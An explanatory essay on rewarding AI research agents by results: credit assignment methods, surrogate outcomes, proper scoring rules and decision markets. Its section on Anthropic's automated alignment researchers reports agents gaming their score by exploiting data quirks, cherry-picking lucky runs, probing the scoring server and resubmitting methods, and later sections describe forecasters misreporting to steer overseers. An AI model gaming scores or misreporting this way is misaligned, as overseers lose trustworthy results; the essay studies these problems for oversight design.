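Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, list four weaknesses of the usual ways to estimate how much an action contributed to later rewards. Averaging whole returns is noisy. Forecasts of future reward, such as V(s), go wrong when two situations look alike but differ underneath. Some methods use time as a stand-in for relevance and give the most recent actions the most credit. The learner finds out only about the actions it took in each episode. Giving recent actions the most credit suits research particularly badly, because the choice of question comes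 first and can matter more than anything the team does later.

### Subtracting what another choice would have produced

A *counterfactual baseline* makes the comparison explicit. The credit for a choice a is

R(a) − E[R(a′)]

where R(a) is the result, a′ is the alternative, and both start from the same situation. If the alternative to A is B, which is worth 6 on average, A earns 100 − 6 = 94 when it succeeds and 0 − 6 = −6 when it fails. Over many trials this averages 4, the true advantage of A over B, but nine times out of ten the credit is −6.

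Some of that noise is luck that the learner can identify afterwards. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) let the baseline depend on later events. Suppose a project yields 20 in a field where projects usually yield 10, but a new instrument arrived halfway through and raised the usual yield to 22. Subtracting 22 instead of 10 lowers the project's credit from 10 to −2. Mesnard and colleagues require that the later events contain no information about the agent's actions. If the project had built the instrument, this baseline would remove the credit for its main achievement.

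Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, show how easily credit for skill and credit for luck get mixed up. Their agent first picks one of two branches. On the skill branch, one last action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0, whatever it does. An agent that acts at random averages 0.5 on either branch, so ordinary methods don't distinguish between them. Li and colleagues argue that the first choice deserves more credit on a winning path through the skill branch, and that the last action on the luck branch deserves none. None of the prominent earlier methods they tested got both right.

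Their method replaces some of the agent's choices with random ones, keeps everything else the same where possible, and measures how much the result drops. For a win on the skill branch, which involves two choices, replacing the last choice lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.5, a drop of 0.5. Replacing the first lowers it to 0.75, a drop of 0.25, because half the time the agent stays on the skill branch and still wins. Replacing both gives a drop of 0.5. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages the extra drop from replacing each choice over every order of replacement. The first choice gets (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125 and the last gets (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375.

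All of this requires knowing what the replaced choice would have led to. In a simulator, the learner can try that choice and see. For a real trial, Zhang says one must restore the same situation, take each action, continue in the same way, and score both results by the same standard. The average difference between the results is then an unbiased estimate of the choice's effect.

Without such trials, a laboratory's records may not even show which direction was better. Zhang proves this with an example that translates easily to research. Before every project, a laboratory gets an unrecorded hint, which favours A half the time and B the other half. The laboratory always follows the hint, and every project succeeds. In one possible world, A would have worked every time, while B works only when the hint favours it, so A's success rate would be 100% and B's 50%. In another, A and B are swapped.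 The records are identical in both worlds, as in Babichenko's example, and the laboratory could tell the worlds apart only by sometimes ignoring the hint, for instance by choosing at random.

### Working backwards from the result

Harutyunyan and colleagues reverse the usual question. Their method, *hindsight credit assignment*, starts from a result and asks how much more likely the agent is to have made a certain choice, given that the result happened. Let π(a) be how often the agent makes choice a, and h(a | z) how often it turns out to have made that choice among the episodes that end with return z. The credit for a is

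(1 − π(a) / h(a | z)) × z

If the choice made no difference to the result, h equals π and the credit is zero.

Suppose a laboratory picks a bold direction 20% of the time and a cautious one 80%. Bold directions lead to a discovery worth 100 in 30% of cases and cautious directions in 5%, and the rest yield nothing. The laboratory then makes a discovery 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% of the time, with 60% of its discoveries coming from bold directions and 40% from cautious ones. When a bold direction leads to a discovery, the choice is credited with (1 − 0.2/0.6) × 100, or about 67. When a cautious direction does, the choice is credited with (1 − 0.8/0.4) × 100 = −100, because a bold choice would have been more likely to lead to a discovery. Averaged over successes and failures, bold choices are credited with 20 and cautious ones with −5, which is exactly how far their average results, 30 and 5,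 are from the laboratory's average of 10.

The example depends on knowing that 60% of discoveries come from bold directions. A laboratory with only one discovery in its history would estimate h as 1 for the direction that produced it, and so would give that direction positive credit even if it was the cautious one.

Hindsight helps with delay when the learner can gather enough episodes. In one of Harutyunyan and colleagues' tests, the agent's first choice decides whether it ends with a reward or a penalty, but the situations in between look the same whichever option it picked. Over 100 runs, a method that relied on forecasts from those identical situations failed to learn. A method that waited for the whole return learned, but did worse as the researchers added random rewards along the way. Hindsight based on the final situation performed best under this noise. Hindsight based on the total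 return did about as well as the method that waited for the whole return, because it also had to learn the pattern of the noise.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler way to calculate the ratio h/π for AI agents. If the effect of each action is certain and the task ends in success or failure, the ratio equals the chance of success after the step divided by the chance before it. The method estimates both chances by pooling many attempts at a task and merging identical situations. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it raised the success rate by up to 24.6 percentage points compared with giving every step the same credit. Unlike a simulated agent, a research team rarely returns to a situation it has already been in, and the effects of its actions are seldom certain.

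In another approach, a language model judges how likely each action was after seeing the outcome. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduced this method for agents that work over many steps. The method needs no pool of similar projects, but Zhang classes such scores as proxies until someone checks them against real alternatives.

### Running the rest of the project again

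The most direct way to value a step is to stop there, finish the task many times, and count the successes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did this for solutions to mathematics problems. From each step, a language model wrote N completions, and the researchers compared the final answers with the known one. They defined two scores:

soft score = (completions that reach the correct answer) / N

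hard score = 1 if any completion reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

If three completions out of eight are correct, the soft score is 0.375 and the hard score is 1. Using eight completions per step, the researchers scored the steps of about 170,000 solutions to school problems and 270,000 solutions to competition problems, then trained a model to predict the hard scores. Using that model's predictions as rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the competition problems. Rewarding whole solutions instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, respectively.

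The hard score matched hand labels on 86% of 160 steps when it used four completions. More completions made it less accurate, probably because a strong model occasionally recovers from a bad step. Soft scores kept improving with more completions. In research too, one eventual success after a choice would be weak evidence that the choice was good.

A two-year research programme might have a major decision every six months, starting on the first day. The time remaining after the four decisions would be 24, 18, 12 and 6 months, or five years in total. Finishing the programme eight times from each decision would therefore take 40 years of work, and would value only the choices the team made. Valuing one alternative at each decision the same way would take another 40 years. People also cannot forget what they learned on the first attempt.

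AI agents are easier to reset. An overseer can save an agent's files and memory and start eight copies from the same point. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) trains agents partly by restarting them at intermediate points of successful attempts. But copying an agent does not speed up a year-long experiment or return a field to its state before a rival published. Scoring a step by completing the task also allows reward hacking again, as MONA's loan experiment showed.

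### Credit for finding out

These methods are meant to trace a result to its causes. Exploratory choices need separate treatment because they can be right even when their most likely result is a loss.

Suppose a direction takes resources worth 4 and has a 0.3 probability of producing a result worth 10. Starting it without testing it first has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so the overseer should decline. A probe that takes resources worth 0.5 would reveal whether the direction works. The overseer would then start only if it does, for a net gain of 6. Probing therefore has an expected value of 0.3 × 6 − 0.5 = 1.3. Before subtracting the resources used by the probe, the expected gain is 1.8. This is the *value of information*, the expected gain from deciding better after learning a result.

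Yet 70% of the time the probe shows that the direction does not work, and the agent loses 0.5. If the agent's reward equals its profit, it will eventually learn to probe, because it gains 5.5 the other 30% of the time and so profits on average. But an agent that probes five times has a 17% chance of seeing only losses. If the overseer instead gives 1 for a profit and −1 for a loss, probing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average and doing nothing earns 0, so more data would only make the agent surer that it should stop probing.

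An overseer could correct for this by rewarding negative results, but their value depends on what the agent would have done without them. In this example, the agent would not have pursued the direction without the probe, so a negative result changes no decision and all the probe's value comes from positive results. If success were worth 15 instead of 10, starting without the probe would have an expected value of 0.5, and the agent would go ahead. Each negative result would then save it 4, and all the probe's value would come from those savings. An overseer could instead reward each probe with its expected value, 1.3 when success is worth 10, however it turned out. But the overseer would need to know the 0.3 chance of success and the value of 10 beforehand, so this is approval in advance again.

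Rewarding an agent for the information it gains removes the need for the forecast, but the agent can game the reward. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. A question with a 30% chance of "yes" has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so a probe that settles it would earn 0.88 whichever way it came out. Settling an irrelevant question with even odds would earn a full bit, so the agent could earn more by seeking out such questions. It could also exaggerate its uncertainty beforehand.

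Zhang describes a method called IGPO that ties the information to the goal. The credit for step t is

log P(success | everything up to t) − log P(success | everything up to t − 1)

This removes the reward for irrelevant questions, but it penalizes probes that return useful bad news. In the example, a probe that raises the estimated chance of success from 30% to 100% scores 1.2, and one that lowers it to 1% scores −3.4. The method also needs this estimate to be reliable. If the agent can influence the estimate, it can earn credit by making its project look promising.

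A related problem is that when training adds up scores for intermediate steps, an agent can collect many safe, high-scoring steps that contribute nothing to the answer. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, instead values a position by its worst future step, so good steps cannot make up for a bad one. That makes sense for a proof, where one error ruins the argument, but it could harm exploration, because one failed probe would lower the score of a sensible plan.

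### Early measures that stand in for late results

An overseer who cannot wait for the final result may reward something that arrives sooner, such as a pilot's score, a benchmark or the number of citations after two years. Statisticians call such a measure a *surrogate outcome*. For it to replace the late result fully, the choice must affect the late result only through the surrogate:

P(late result | surrogate, choice) = P(late result | surrogate)

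Once the overseer knows the pilot's score, also knowing which direction produced it should not change the forecast of the late result. The link between score and late result must also be the same in new projects as in the old ones from which the overseer learned it.

Suppose that 50% of past projects with a successful pilot eventually succeeded, compared with 10% of the others. The usual approach passes its pilot 40% of the time, so its chance of final success is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. A new approach passes 80% of the time, which suggests a chance of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But if the new approach passes mainly because it suits the conditions of the pilot, perhaps only 20% of its successful pilots lead to final success. Its actual chance is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%, so an overseer who chose it based on the 42% estimate has picked the worse approach.

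Medicine has had this problem too. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A large trial in the late 1980s found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

Rewarding a surrogate can itself make it a worse predictor of the late result. Before anyone trains on a pilot's score, a high score may mostly reflect good ideas, but training favours any way of raising the score, including ways that do nothing for the late result. Once an agent starts to optimise a surrogate, the surrogate's past record is therefore weaker evidence, and the overseer needs a later check that the agent cannot optimise.

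### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Two studies from Anthropic in 2026 show how far rewarding results can go when they arrive quickly. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents an open problem: how to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the *performance gap recovered*,

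PGR = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

where the strong model has learned from the weak teacher, and the best possible score is what it achieves when trained on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means it does no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak supervision cost nothing.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its predictions to a separate server that returned the PGR. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

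The researchers then applied the agents' two best ideas to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, one of the leading methods improved the result by half a point, within the noise. The researchers suspected that their simple way of getting judgements from the model was the cause, and they tried only one idea. Still, PGR on small models was evidently an imperfect guide to usefulness on large ones.

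The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, selected lucky training runs, and used the scoring server to learn about the correct answers. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work, and a limit that low would also have removed most of the feedback the agents were learning from.

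In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used a stronger design on ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents saw scores from three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

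(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that achieves 0.8 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third therefore scores 0, so an agent cannot do well by neglecting a benchmark. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, and they kept another benchmark hidden.

The best methods achieved between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the possible improvement. On all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and improved behaviour almost everywhere in Petri, an automated audit that converses with a model to draw out bad behaviour. Optimising a single benchmark did not produce results that generalised. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods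 (2.4%) as cheating, and none of those became a reported result. In two thirds of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

#### Who chose the directions

Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the participants could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In a separate test that bears more directly on choosing directions, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose the direction in another 30. Both groups of runs did about equally well.

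In April, by contrast, starting directions had made a difference. When Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, vague starting point, the team improved faster and ended higher than a team without these starting points, whose members soon converged on similar ideas. Detailed instructions made things worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and training rushed into full experiments, while agents left to themselves first ran small tests of the assumption behind an idea, even though nobody rewarded them for gathering information.

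Wen and colleagues also argue against choosing ideas by score alone. A method may score badly because of a training setting that is easy to fix. A search guided only by scores may then abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent that reads the training logs can find the fault and try again. Even in a setting built around results, the agents did better when they also used the reasons for a result.

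The agents could choose their own methods largely because testing was fast. In the August study, a bad choice used about half an hour of training, and the score soon exposed it. Telling a 10% success rate from a 5% one requires 860 trials, which would take a laboratory 43 years but would take the agents less than two weeks at their pace of roughly 150 methods in 48 hours. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas may make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible when testing an idea takes little time, but it gives no reason to expect the same when each test takes two years.

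People had also decided beforehand which problems were worth solving and how to measure success. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem for the April study that was unusually well suited to automation. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, described proposing directions as the only meaningful role people had left in that study. The August result suggests that people may no longer need to suggest methods for problems like these, but it does not test whether agents can choose the problems.

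Chen and colleagues expect slow feedback to become an obstacle. Some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, and observing them reliably could take many long runs. They propose training models to forecast experimental results and finding easily collected early measures that predict resource-intensive late ones. They also worry that alignment research will advance more slowly than AI capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

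### Whether bad strategy shows itself in time

One reply to all these difficulties is that people eventually notice bad strategy. If a company's head of marketing is poor, people see that new customers are not arriving, and if its head of technology is poor, they see that its website keeps failing. An overseer could tell an AI agent to build a profitable business, then reward it only after waiting an extra year to check for fraud. The overseer would have to recognise success and be patient, but would not have to understand the strategy.

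The usual objection is that feedback of this kind is slow and scarce. If each attempt takes five years and an agent needs the result of one before improving the next, it gets four results in twenty years. Running a thousand attempts at once produces more data, but the first results still take five years. Defenders of the argument answer that people landed on the Moon without practising on earlier Moon landings. A capable agent could likewise use skills learned on shorter tasks to plan for a distant reward.

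That answer may be right about what agents can do, but it doesn't solve the overseer's problem. If an agent is already good at long-term planning, the overseer can reward it at the end without teaching it each step. But the overseer still needs results from choices of research direction to find out whether the agent makes them well, and to correct it if it doesn't. Waiting for results is also a poor safeguard when a failure does irreversible harm, which is why even people who make the argument exempt bridges and AI alignment.

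People are also more likely to eventually notice failures than missed opportunities. A laboratory that chooses direction B every year will succeed in about six years out of ten, and each success will be worth 10. Nothing in its record will look like bad strategy, although direction A would have been worth two thirds more on average.

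## Scoring forecasts for every option and sometimes choosing at random

A laboratory that mistakenly picks direction B over A every year could discover its mistake if someone forecast how A would do and the laboratory occasionally tried A. Some people would base supervision on these two steps. Before each decision, the overseer asks forecasters how likely each option is to succeed, including those unlikely to be chosen. The overseer pays the forecasters for accuracy and occasionally picks an option at random to see how some of the unpromising ones turn out.

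The economist Robin Hanson proposed a market version in 1999. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, Hanson gives the example of an aid organisation considering a water purification project. The organisation opens markets on how much this project and competing ones would reduce deaths, then compares the prices. Farquhar and colleagues list a prediction market as one possible source of approval under MONA. The overseer then no longer has to understand the research directions, but does have to give forecasters an incentive to forecast honestly.

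### Paying for honest probabilities

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. Let p be the forecast probability of success, and let y be 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. One common rule pays 1 − (y − p)². A forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports p then expects

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. A scoring rule is *proper* if no other report has a higher expected payment than the honest one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that a flat fee of $5 is also proper, since lying doesn't increase it, but it gives forecasters no reason to be accurate. Under a *strictly proper* rule, an honest report pays more on average than any other.

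The middle term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. Unlike a weather forecaster, a forecaster who advises on research can lower this term by steering the overseer towards a more predictable direction.

### When only the chosen option produces a result

Suppose research directions A and B are worth the same if they succeed, and that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 10%. The overseer asks one expert for both probabilities, runs the direction with the higher forecast, and scores only that forecast. If the expert is honest, the overseer runs A and the expert expects a score of 0.75. If the expert reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the overseer runs B and the expert expects a score of 0.91. The overseer doesn't find out that the forecast for A was badly wrong, because nobody runs A.

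The expert can also gain by exaggerating a direction's chance of success. In the original figures, success is worth 100 for A and 10 for B, and B has a 60% chance of succeeding. If A's real chance is 5%, B is the better choice. An honest expert gets B chosen and expects a score of 0.76. An expert who reports 10% for A makes it look worth 10, so the overseer runs A, and the expert expects 0.95. Expected scores are higher for more predictable directions, and a long shot is very predictable because it will almost certainly fail.

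Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem extends beyond one formula. As Hudson (2024) restates their result in *Joint Scoring Rules*, when a single expert advises an overseer who always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both that the expert reports honestly on the best option and that the overseer picks it. The theorem does not apply to rules that give higher scores for good outcomes, but to use one, the overseer must first decide how good each outcome is.

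Markets have a related problem. In Hanson's original design, each option has its own market, and traders get their money back on the options that nobody takes. The design therefore pays nothing for a warning that steers an overseer away from a bad direction, although such warnings are among the most useful things a forecaster can offer. Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Market prices imply a two-thirds chance that solar will be profitable and a two-fifths chance that wind will be. One trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. If the trader corrects solar's price, the company invests in wind and the trader earns nothing, because the solar trades are refunded. If the trader instead claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and the trader expects a profit of 2/9 from knowing that solar will probably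 fail.

### Giving every option a chance

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), the same four researchers, Chen, Kash and colleagues, prove that a payment rule can be strictly proper, meaning that an honest forecast always has a higher expected payment than any other, if and only if every option always has some chance of being run. To see why every option needs some chance, suppose the overseer will never run option k, and two experts disagree only about k. No result can distinguish their reports, so at least one of them could submit the other's forecast without expecting to lose by it, and honesty is therefore not strictly better for both.

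The other direction is a recipe. The overseer picks at random, using known probabilities that may favour the best-looking option heavily, and divides the score by the probability of the option picked:

payment = [1 − (y − p)²] / (probability of picking that option)

In the example with equal payoffs, an honest expert now expects a score of 0.75 + 0.91 = 1.66. An expert who reports 5% for A expects 0.5475 + 0.91, or about 1.46. The expert gains nothing by steering the choice, because these totals are the same whatever probabilities the overseer uses. An option chosen a tenth as often counts ten times as much when it is chosen.

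The drawback is that payments can become very large. If B has only a 1% chance of being picked and the overseer happens to pick it, the expert's score is multiplied by 100. The table shows what happens as the overseer experiments less, assuming that a success is worth 10, so that A is worth 5 on average and B is worth 1. The last column gives the number of decisions needed with honest reports, and the same number with the false report about A, to show that honesty earns the expert more, at the 5% significance level and 80% power used earlier.

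| Chance of running the option that looks worse | Multiplier on its score | Average value lost per decision | Decisions needed with each kind of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | about 150 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.4 | about 2,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.04 | about 26,000 |

A human expert who understands the formula can be honest from the start, but an AI agent that learns from its rewards has to discover that honesty leads to higher rewards. With a 1% chance, the evidence for this arrives very slowly. Hudson points out that, in general, arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

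A budget limits how small the probabilities can be. If the score never exceeds 1 and the overseer can pay at most 20, every option needs at least a 5% chance. With ten options, the nine worst-looking ones together get at least 45%, which leaves at most 55% for the favourite. With twenty options, each gets exactly 5%, so the forecasts no longer affect the choice. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would pass the risk of large payments to a third party. This eases the budget limit, but the overseer would still sometimes have to run bad options.

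People may refuse to follow the random draw. Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The manager must be willing to hire the slower one if the draw selects them, which the paper calls "simply not credible behavior". If the expert expects the overseer to ignore the draw when it picks a hopeless option, that option has no real chance of being chosen, and the incentive to forecast it honestly disappears. The proof also assumes that experts care only about their average payment, however rare the large payments are, and that they consider each report by itself. A trader who will report again later may still gain by misleading the others first.

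Statisticians call dividing by the probability *inverse-probability weighting*, and it is a standard tool for *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. After each pick, the learner records the reward divided by the probability of picking that option, and records zero for every other option. The average of an option's records estimates its value. If the learner picks B one time in ten and B always yields 6, it records 60 for B a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 6. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used decision scores of this kind in simulations where the relevant information was spread across several learning agents.

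Random choice would also settle Babichenko's example, in which the observer could not tell whether the decision-maker was right to play safe. Suppose the decision-maker had to take the risky project in 5% of rounds, chosen at random. In the disputed rounds, the risky project's chance of paying 3 is either 80% or 40%, and about a dozen forced trials would usually show which. Only a third of rounds are disputed, so getting a dozen such trials would take about 700 rounds.

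### Paying for a recommendation instead

An overseer who dislikes running bad options can ask the expert which one to run and pay the expert a share of the result. With the original figures, an expert with a 1% share earns 0.10 on average by recommending A and 0.06 by recommending B. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that an overseer who wants the highest average value can get an honest recommendation this way without randomising.

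In 2020, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer asked what such an expert can be made to reveal besides its recommendation. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises their answer as only the expected value of the recommended option. For example, the expert could name an option, forecast its value as m, and receive m × u − m²/2 once the actual value, u, is known. If the option's true average is v, the expert expects m × v − m²/2, which reaches its maximum of v²/2 when m equals v. The expert therefore does best by naming the best option and forecasting its value honestly. Recommending A would earn the expert 50 on average, and recommending B would earn 18. The overseer learns that A is worth 10, but learns only that B is worth no more than 10.

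These *decision scoring rules* bring back the problems of rewarding results. The expert who recommends A loses 50 nine times out of ten and gains 950 the tenth time. The overseer also has to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers hard in general. This valuation can fail altogether if the outcome changes what the overseer wants or can honestly report.

Experts may also have a stake in the decision itself, and the people who know most about a research direction often want to work on it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who is choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony and consults a weather forecaster whose relative owns the hall. If a booking is worth 0.3 to the forecaster, the mayor can pay 0.3 less whenever she books the hall, and an ordinary proper score then rewards honest forecasts again. This requires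 her to know the figure. If she knows it only roughly, Boutilier can bound how much the forecaster will lie but cannot rule out lying. His example is also easier than research because everyone sees whether it rained, whatever the mayor chose.

An AI agent that proposes its own projects has a stake in getting them approved. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* considers agents whose reported confidence affects whether they get approval, which gives them access to the task's reward. Scoring such an agent's confidence does not make the agent honest if it values approval more than the score.

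### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two experts and pay each for beating the other. With two experts, the first receives

(y − p₂)² − (y − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the option that the overseer ran. The second receives the same amount with the sign reversed. Steering the overseer to a more predictable option would raise both experts' accuracy equally, so neither gains.

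The overseer takes the most favourable forecast for each option and runs the option that looks best. In the earlier example, the payoffs are equal, and A has a 50% chance of success and B has 10%. If the first expert understates A's chance as 5% while the second is honest, the overseer still runs A, and the first expert loses 0.2025 on average. If both understate it, the overseer runs B and both receive nothing, so either could gain 0.2025 by telling the truth about A. If one exaggerates B's chance to 90%, the overseer runs B, and the honest expert gains 0.64 from the one who exaggerated.

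Hudson proves that with zero-sum scores, whenever neither expert can gain by changing their report, the overseer runs the best option and both experts have forecast it honestly. The overseer doesn't need to choose at random, and no other kind of score guarantees this result. In a small simulated environment, training on zero-sum scores made the forecasts more accurate and improved the overseer's choices. It could also remove manipulation that a model had learned earlier.

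The guarantee may cover less than the overseer wants, because experts have no reason to lie about the option they expect the overseer to reject, but little reason to be careful about it. Competition still discourages large errors. For example, if B's real chance were 40% and one expert reported 0%, the other could report 51%, get B run, and gain about 0.15. Hudson also describes an overseer who always runs an option that the experts disagree about. This rule makes honesty strictly best for every option, but the proof relies heavily on all the experts knowing the true probabilities.

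Hudson's main results also assume this, and it is the least realistic assumption for research. Two scientists assessing a new direction will usually disagree, in good faith, about whether its chance is 5% or 10%. An overseer who always believes the more favourable forecast would then lean towards the direction with the most exaggerated estimate. Averaging the two forecasts also works in theory when there are exactly two experts and the overseer's preferences are consistent enough, and it seems a more sensible way to handle honest disagreement.

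#### Which outcomes to forecast

All these payments require the overseer to say beforehand what the experts should forecast. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, show how that can go wrong. In their example, an organisation can keep its old software or install a new version. It values exceeding its target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0.

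| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.60 |
| New software | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

Keeping the old software is slightly better. But if the forecast only distinguishes success from failure, and the organisation treats the outcomes within each group as equally likely, the old software looks worth 7.40 and the new one 7.75. A perfectly accurate forecast therefore leads to the wrong choice. In research, "the project fails" can similarly cover both a failure that rules out an important hypothesis and one that teaches nothing.

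The overseer could not read an answer that included every detail. Hudson and colleagues instead want the expert to supply the simplest set of outcomes that would lead to the right decision, but they prove that no payment can ensure this in general with one expert. If a crude description is sometimes enough, it must get the top score in those cases. The expert could then give the same description when it isn't enough, and the overseer would not know that anything was missing.

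With two experts, the first proposes a set of outcomes and scores higher for a simpler set. The second may split the outcomes further. If the split changes the overseer's decision, the first loses 4 points to the second, which is more than it could gain by simplifying. The first expert therefore leaves out only detail that would not change the decision. In a variant, the first expert can cancel the penalty by adding detail that changes the decision back.

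The researchers tried the idea on code. Claude Opus 5 proposed tests, and Claude Sonnet 5 had to pick the better of two programs from the tests alone. Opus 5 wrote nearly 14 tests on average when simply asked for them. When pressed to be brief, it wrote just under two, but Sonnet 5 then chose less well. Telling Opus 5 to act as if it were playing one of the two-expert games led to fewer tests and better choices than the ordinary prompts did, although no second expert ever replied. Training eight open models on the payments reduced the number of tests for six of them, mostly without making the judge less accurate. These results are encouraging for cases where more information exists and the overseer only needs help finding it, but nobody could split an outcome that none of the experts had thought of.

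### Whether conditional markets measure effects

An overseer needs to know how well a direction would do as a result of being funded, which statisticians write as P(success | do(fund)). A market that refunds bets on rejected options instead estimates how well the direction does in the cases where the overseer funds it, written P(success | fund).

In the version of A with a pilot year, a good pilot raises the chance of success from 10% to 18%. If traders expect the overseer to see the pilot's results and continue only if they are good, they will price A's success at 18%. An overseer who took that price as a reason to commit to A before the pilot would overestimate its chance of success by 8 percentage points.

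*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the objection in 2015, comparing the problem to the hidden common causes that mislead epidemiologists. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued it more forcefully ten years later in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (futarchy is Hanson's name for government by conditional markets). In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pays $1 for heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin. A trader should pay more for B even though it is less likely to land heads. If other people discover that B always lands tails, they will bid it down and the trader will get a refund, and if they discover that it always lands heads, the trader will win.

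Somebody tried this on the forecasting site Manifold, with B's nature to be revealed a day before trading closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, B's price rose to 90%. Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can fix the problem as long as low prices cancel the bets, because beliefs about what would happen after a cancellation never affect anyone's payout. The theorem of Chen, Kash and colleagues holds for the same reason.

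Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are biased but attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price and before the decision is made. In the Manifold test, the prices were right once everyone knew what coin B was, and those prices determined which coin was flipped. Hanson advises letting people with inside information trade, announcing the time of the decision, and using only the prices just before it.

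In Dynomight's harder case, the decision has no fixed time. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser decides immediately and a 1-in-30 chance that coin B's nature is revealed first. A contract on B then breaks even at about 74 cents, so the organiser may flip B when A is better. The error can be large, since by the same arithmetic B would still cost 62 cents, and beat A, if its chance of being the good coin were only 45%. Hanson would hold a separate market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. That works if the overseer decides by the market's price and has no private reasons, but research funders usually have private reasons, such as confidential reviews and unpublished results.

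Randomising also deals with private reasons, since a coin toss carries no information about the project. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes the market would otherwise approve, because that does much less harm than adopting bad changes at random. A reader replied that this works only if bets pay out solely on the random decisions, because otherwise the randomly rejected changes are mixed in with those rejected for a reason. Even then, Hanson's version gives unbiased estimates only of what happens when a change is rejected, while an overseer of research mostly wants to know what the rejected directions would have produced.

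Restricting bets to the random cases weakens the deterrent against manipulating prices. If only 1% of decisions are random, a laboratory that bids up its own project risks its money only in those cases, but the inflated price may influence the other 99%. Making the stakes a hundred times larger would restore the deterrent, but that is the same multiplier that a forecaster's score needed.

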